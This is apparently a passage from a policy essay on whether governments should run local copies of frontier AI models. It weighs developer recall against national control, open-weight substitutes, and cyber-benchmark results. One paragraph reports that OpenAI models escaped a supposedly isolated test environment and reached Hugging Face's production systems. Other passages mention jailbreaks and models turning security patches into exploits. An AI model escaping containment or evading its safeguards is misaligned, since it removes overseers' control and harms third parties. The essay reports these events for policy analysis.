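1. Some serious faults appear only after people have started using a model.
2. Undoing such a fault means stopping or changing every working copy.
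3. Local control puts some copies beyond the developer's reach.
4. Nobody else will stop or change those copies as reliably as the developer.

Local control therefore makes such faults harder to undo.

The argument is persuasive for local copies of the weights but weak for in-country hosting, because a developer still has access to a model that it operates in Mumbai or Abu Dhabi. How much a developer can undo also depends on the kind of control a government has. A law that lets Britain inspect a model does not limit the developer's ability to recall it, but an order forbidding a shutdown removes most of that ability.

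| Premise | In-country hosting | Local copy | National control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults appear late | True | True, and the developer may get no usage records | True |
| Undoing them means reaching every copy | Depends on the fault | Depends on the fault | Depends on the fault |
| Copies are beyond the developer's reach | False unless the host seizes the machines | True unless the copy needs a lease and the lock holds | True only if the state forbids a shutdown or takes over the machines |
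| Nobody else acts as reliably | Matters little while the developer can act | Depends on the fault and the host | Matters once the state has overridden the developer |

Examples of faults discovered after release are easy to find. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery only after release, and the order against Fable came three days after it went on sale. But a recall does not help with every such fault. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had escaped a test environment the company believed was isolated. They reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who had reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the environment. A ministry that carelessly connects a sound model to its power grid could have a similar accident, and it would need to fix its own network, not the weights.

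### When a host would act

Suppose a developer warns a ministry that its copy has a fault. A self-interested ministry would compare the harm it expects to suffer with the cost of going without the model. It would stop the model if

p × s × H > C

Here p is the probability, in the ministry's view, that the fault is real, H is the total harm the fault would do, s is the share of that harm that falls on the ministry's own country, and C is the cost of going without the model. With invented numbers, let H be 100 and C be 10:

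| Fault | p × s × H | What the ministry does |
|---|---|---|
| The model leaks the ministry's secrets | 0.9 × 1 × 100 = 90 | Stops it |
| The model helps criminals attack networks, mostly abroad | 0.9 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 | Keeps it |
| The warning concerns a grave danger at home, but the ministry doubts it | 0.05 × 1 × 100 = 5 | Keeps it |

When the model leaks secrets, the ministry may act faster than the developer would, since it has no paying customers to disappoint. But it can't write the fix itself, and installing it slowly could be dangerous. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Something similar could happen to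 a public chatbot that runs on a ministry's old copy of the model, because attackers know what kind of weakness to look for once the developer has announced a fix.

A ministry has less reason to correct a fault in its model when the victims are foreign. It has even less reason if the fault is an ability that its own intelligence service uses, because that ability is then why it wanted the model.

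Doubt can also be reasonable. In June the US government considered Fable's jailbreak serious enough to justify a worldwide order, while Anthropic publicly called it narrow. A French ministry with its own copy could sensibly have trusted Anthropic's statement, since the company knew the model best, and kept the model running. That would have avoided a pointless outage if Anthropic was right, but left a dangerous model in use if it was wrong.

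Developers can misjudge faults too, and they lose revenue when they withdraw a model. The claim that nobody acts as reliably as the developer is therefore too strong. The argument can do without it, though, because a host usually has to wait for the developer's warning. If a developer finds and acts on a fault with probability 0.8, it can recall a model that it hosts everywhere with that probability. If ten states hold copies and each complies 95% of the time, independently, the earlier ten-state calculation makes a complete recall much less likely:

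0.8 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.48

Even very dependable hosts lower the figure, because each adds another decision that could go wrong. Hosts could make up for this only by finding and fixing serious faults that the developer had missed.

### The host knows more about its own hospital

Hosts might well find some of those faults. A hospital in Lyon would notice if a model began recommending a drug that French doctors no longer use. The hospital could turn off only that function within minutes, while staff in San Francisco might take a week to understand the complaint.

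*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) makes this case for companies that use AI. Wang opposes the view that the developer of a frontier model should have the strongest say because it sees dangerous abilities first. The main examples of that view are Dario Amodei's June essay on blocking unsafe models and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's decisions to capability thresholds, risk reports and executive approval. Wang objects that this gives a developer "authority without consequence", since the customer has to answer for what goes wrong, and that the developer does not know each customer's contracts, regulators or approval rules.

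Wang also compares official guidance from the EU, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada. Most of it makes organisations that deploy AI systems responsible for how they use them. Even the EU, which puts the heaviest duties on developers, requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them and keep logs.

Wang calls the opposing view "frontier-provider sovereignty", which somewhat overstates it, because Amodei also wants governments to be able to block a model. The two sides are also closer than the name suggests because Wang would leave developers with strong authority over the most dangerous abilities and give customers the final decision only on particular actions, such as sending a payment or changing a patient's record.

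Wang's principle that power should go with consequences is harder to apply to states. A hospital that keeps a bad medical model mostly harms its own patients, but a defence ministry that keeps a model good at breaking into networks may harm hospitals in other countries. By the same principle, the ministry should not decide alone whether to keep it.

Local knowledge also doesn't justify removing the developer's off switch. If a developer runs its model on machines in France, the French government can already shut those machines down, so either of them can stop a faulty model. Giving the ministry a disconnected copy would only remove the developer's ability to stop it. The hospital in Lyon would gain more from detailed logs and the power to turn off individual functions, which a developer could provide without handing over any weights.

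### One switch for the whole world

When either of two parties can stop a model, a serious fault is less likely to stay in use, but a country is more likely to lose a model for a bad reason. The June order showed that this danger is real. Woodward and Rogoyski think it will happen again, because governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works.

They draw on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied how states exploit their position at the centre of financial and communication networks. Such a state can cut others off and watch what passes through. A developer that hosts a model for the whole world gives its government both opportunities. The usage records that help OpenAI find a fault could also reveal what a foreign ministry is working on.

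A government can benefit from cutting off access even temporarily, because it can restore access selectively and ask for something in return, such as the limits on cooperation with China that the UAE accepted.

Central control can also spread mistakes. OpenAI sent the flattering version of GPT-4o to its users in about two days, through the same system that later delivered the fix. A disconnected site would probably have missed the faulty update. Someone who broke into a developer's systems might also be able to change a model for every customer at once.

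Satellite navigation is an example of how countries respond to this kind of dependence. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe launched Galileo, China launched BeiDou, and Russia restored its older GLONASS network, together spending tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski note that even close allies paid for duplicate systems because they could not fully trust American assurances.

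The main reply is that a wrongful recall is easier to reverse than a failed one. Fable came back after 19 days, but nobody can recall weights that have leaked from a ministry. This reply is good when the model could cause a catastrophe but weaker for ordinary faults, and it does little to reassure a country that Washington might exclude for years.

But a government can protect itself from an abusive supplier without holding that supplier's weights. It can use several suppliers, keep a fallback, or insist on a lease whose renewal doesn't depend on one company. The danger of a single controller is therefore a strong reason not to rely on only one American developer, but a weaker reason to demand unrestricted copies of its best model.

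### Hospitals and network defenders

A sudden recall can do harm even when the reason for it is good. If a model can find security holes, withdrawing it takes it away from the people who use it to repair them, while attackers may be able to carry on with open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the worst outcome for a state as losing frontier AI for defence while its enemies keep something nearly as good.

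Defenders do seem to benefit from AI. In 2025 Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for vulnerabilities, found a critical flaw in the SQLite database engine that only attackers had known about, in time for developers to patch it. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite an IBM study in which organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security saved an average of more than $2 million per breach. But that figure covers many kinds of software, and well-run organisations may be better at both buying AI and containing breaches, so it doesn't establish what a hospital would lose if one frontier model suddenly became unavailable.

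There is also little direct evidence from June. Woodward and Rogoyski describe no injury or successful attack resulting from the withdrawal, but Fable had been available for only three days.

Much everyday defence does not need a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski give sorting logs, prioritising patches and reviewing code as examples. They also point out that AI-run attacks have so far mostly exploited old weaknesses, such as default passwords and unpatched systems. They think a country with little money would almost certainly get more protection from basic security than from training a model. For a hospital with a tested fallback, a recall would be disruptive but not disastrous.

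Developer control can even reduce the damage, because a developer can withdraw a model from the public while keeping it available to hospitals. The early return of Mythos in June similarly favoured essential users, but only American ones. A scheme that also covered foreign hospitals would answer much of this objection, though governments would have to agree on it before an emergency.

### Would states turn to open weights?

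A developer that refuses to supply copies may end up with less control. If Google refuses to let a ministry run Gemini under a lease, the ministry can download Kimi K3, which nobody can recall. Grogan prefers open weights to any closed product for this reason, and cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 with a reported training cost of under $6 million, as evidence that frontier ability no longer requires enormous sums.

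The threat is serious only if open models are good enough to replace closed ones. The most detailed public comparison at the time of Kimi K3's release is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published it on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot released the model. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed.

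The testers used two exercises. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The benchmark measures how far a model gets in turning each vulnerability into an attack, up to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The testers gave the models initial access to the network and a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

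| Result | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Leading American models (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Vulnerabilities taken to full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the network | None | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 for the best two |

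The American average on ExploitBench comes from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, and GLM-5.2's score of zero comes from The Decoder. GLM-5.2, an earlier model from Z.ai, had been the most capable open-weight model for this work.

With only ten attempts at the network exercise, the testers have good evidence that Kimi K3 was worse, but not of exactly how much worse. If its true success rate were 60%, it would have only about a 0.2% chance of succeeding at most once in ten attempts. If the rate were 30%, the chance would be about 15%.

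The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so an ordinary customer would meet refusals that the testers did not. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For a government that wants a hacking tool, the practical gap between the models may therefore be smaller than the table suggests. The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route deliberately built in for the attack. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

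### Newer models and the gap

By December 2026 open models had improved a good deal, but so had closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how far behind an open model is by counting the days since a closed model with at least the same score on an index of general ability first became publicly available. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because it had not changed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI had earlier put the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index.

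Open models are further behind in attacking computer networks, at least on some tests. Britain's AISI found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, then the best open model on its index of cyber ability, was six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

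Other tests suggest near parity. *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked a DeepSeek model second among all models in cybersecurity. In another firm's hacking test, DeepSeek finished only slightly behind Daybreak, a cyber model that OpenAI offers to selected users, according to K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026).

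A gap of a few months can still matter a great deal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no planned route for an attack. With their safeguards off, the two OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to selected partners in late June and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its models went from never succeeding to always succeeding in under five months. A ministry with an open model six months behind could therefore have one that fails at a task the newest models reliably complete.

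Grogan therefore declared parity too early, but his advice to governments looks better than it did in July. A ministry can get most of what it needs for summarising documents, writing code or reviewing logs from Kimi K3.1 Pro, though it probably still has to ask an American company for the strongest tools for finding security holes.

### Do governments actually switch?

Governments already use open weights widely. Woodward and Rogoyski find that most countries outside the leading few fine-tune open-weight models on local data, often to get a model in the national language. But they give no example of a state that asked for a copy of a closed frontier model, was refused, and then used an open one instead.

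After June, India and the UAE expanded their use of OpenAI's hosted models instead. This weakens the prediction of a mass switch but doesn't refute it. Governments that regained access within three weeks had little reason to rebuild their systems, and they might have chosen differently after a longer cutoff.

Limited hardware makes it harder to switch to open models. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, which leaves about 18% for everyone else. Eighteen H100s have enough memory for Kimi K3's weights, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators to serve the model properly. A defence ministry could afford that. A country that wanted to move all its banks and hospitals to open models would need far more, and many such countries would rent the machines from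 American companies.

Open weights can also become harder to obtain. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and warn that China might keep its future models to itself. A government can keep using a model it has already downloaded but may never receive the next one.

Even if a refused ministry does switch to Kimi K3, that model becomes no harder to recall, because its weights are already public. If Anthropic instead gave the ministry an unlocked copy of Fable, a more capable model, nobody could recall that new copy. Heavy demand from governments might persuade companies to publish more weights, but that would take longer and is harder to predict.

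The objection does support offering governments a leased copy. Google has a fair chance of stopping a leased copy of Gemini, while Moonshot cannot stop a downloaded copy of Kimi K3. A ministry that leases Gemini instead of downloading Kimi K3 also gets a better model.

### What safety researchers think of wider custody

Safety researchers have argued much more about publishing weights than about giving a copy to one government. AISI acknowledges that open weights have real benefits, since people can run them privately and a developer cannot change or discontinue them. But it says that the ability to monitor users, improve safeguards and withdraw a model is "lost permanently" once the weights are released. For models with dangerous abilities, it calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

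Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, disagrees. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's escaped models in July, and he thinks the same kind of system could fend off millions of other attacks, a claim Papadatos considers overstated.

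In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who defends open models, tries to test the warnings against events. He quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that if criminals or hostile states got hold of Claude Mythos, "it would be an actual disaster". Lambert thinks GLM-5.3, whose weights are public, later reached the same level, and a month after its release he saw little sign of disaster. He wrote that a leak of Mythos would have sped up existing problems but not changed their nature.

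Then, in October, researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that some people called the month "Black October". Lambert largely kept his view because he thought open models give defenders some balance, but he added, "I'm nervous about it." His evidence covers only hacking, over a short period. It counts against the most alarming predictions about hacking but is irrelevant to the risk of biological weapons.

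These arguments apply only partly to a ministry's private copy. Fewer people can misuse a copy in a locked government building, so the danger that worries AISI and Papadatos is smaller unless the weights leak. But the copy is as hard to recall as open weights if the state refuses, and it lacks most of the benefits that Lambert and Delangue describe. Outside researchers cannot inspect it, and a hospital cannot use it to defend itself.

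### A layered strategy for dependent states

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments reduce their dependence by using several kinds of protection at once, so that losing one model weakens a country's defences but does not remove them. This approach does not require a government to train a frontier model or demand a copy of one.

A government should first negotiate for access. Woodward and Rogoyski want published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and a remedy if the supplier's government breaks its commitments. They also advise important organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different countries, and to regularly practise switching to an open-weight model stored in their own country.

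| Protection | Rough cost, from Woodward and Rogoyski | Who can recall the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted frontier models from two suppliers | No estimate | Each developer, and the host at any local site |
| Domestic machines running open-weight or licensed models | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | The host, plus the developer if a licensed model has a working lease |
| Fine-tuned models for national languages | Under $10 million per model | The host |
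| Testing and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | No model to recall, but the staff help the host decide when to act |

This strategy answers the developer-centred view better than a demand for weights does. Anthropic or OpenAI could still withdraw its newest model everywhere, including from countries that follow the advice. Those countries would fall back on a model some months behind, which is inconvenient but much less frightening than having nothing. The copies that no developer could recall would mostly be of weaker models that anyone can already download.

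The plan has a gap because Woodward and Rogoyski use the word "licensed" without saying what recall terms the licence should contain, and a developer would want at least a lease. If a government runs an unlocked copy of a closed frontier model on domestic machines, mistakes again become harder to undo.

A government that stores the weights of a fallback model also takes over the developer's job of watching for faults, limiting what the model can reach and deciding when to switch it off. Woodward and Rogoyski treat these skills as more important than the ability to train a frontier model. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions when its instructions are ambiguous, and advises users to set explicit limits. If Moonshot finds a worse fault, it can publish a warning but can't repair anyone's copy.

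Britain already follows much of this plan. It has a public supercomputer, Isambard-AI, a government institute that tests frontier models, and a consortium of companies building an open-weight national model. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, though, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is mostly diplomatic, since Britain alone cannot buy a guarantee of continued access to American models.

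The United States gives its own agencies similar advice. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directed the national security agencies to use commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems. A week later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the letter that led the company to withdraw Fable.
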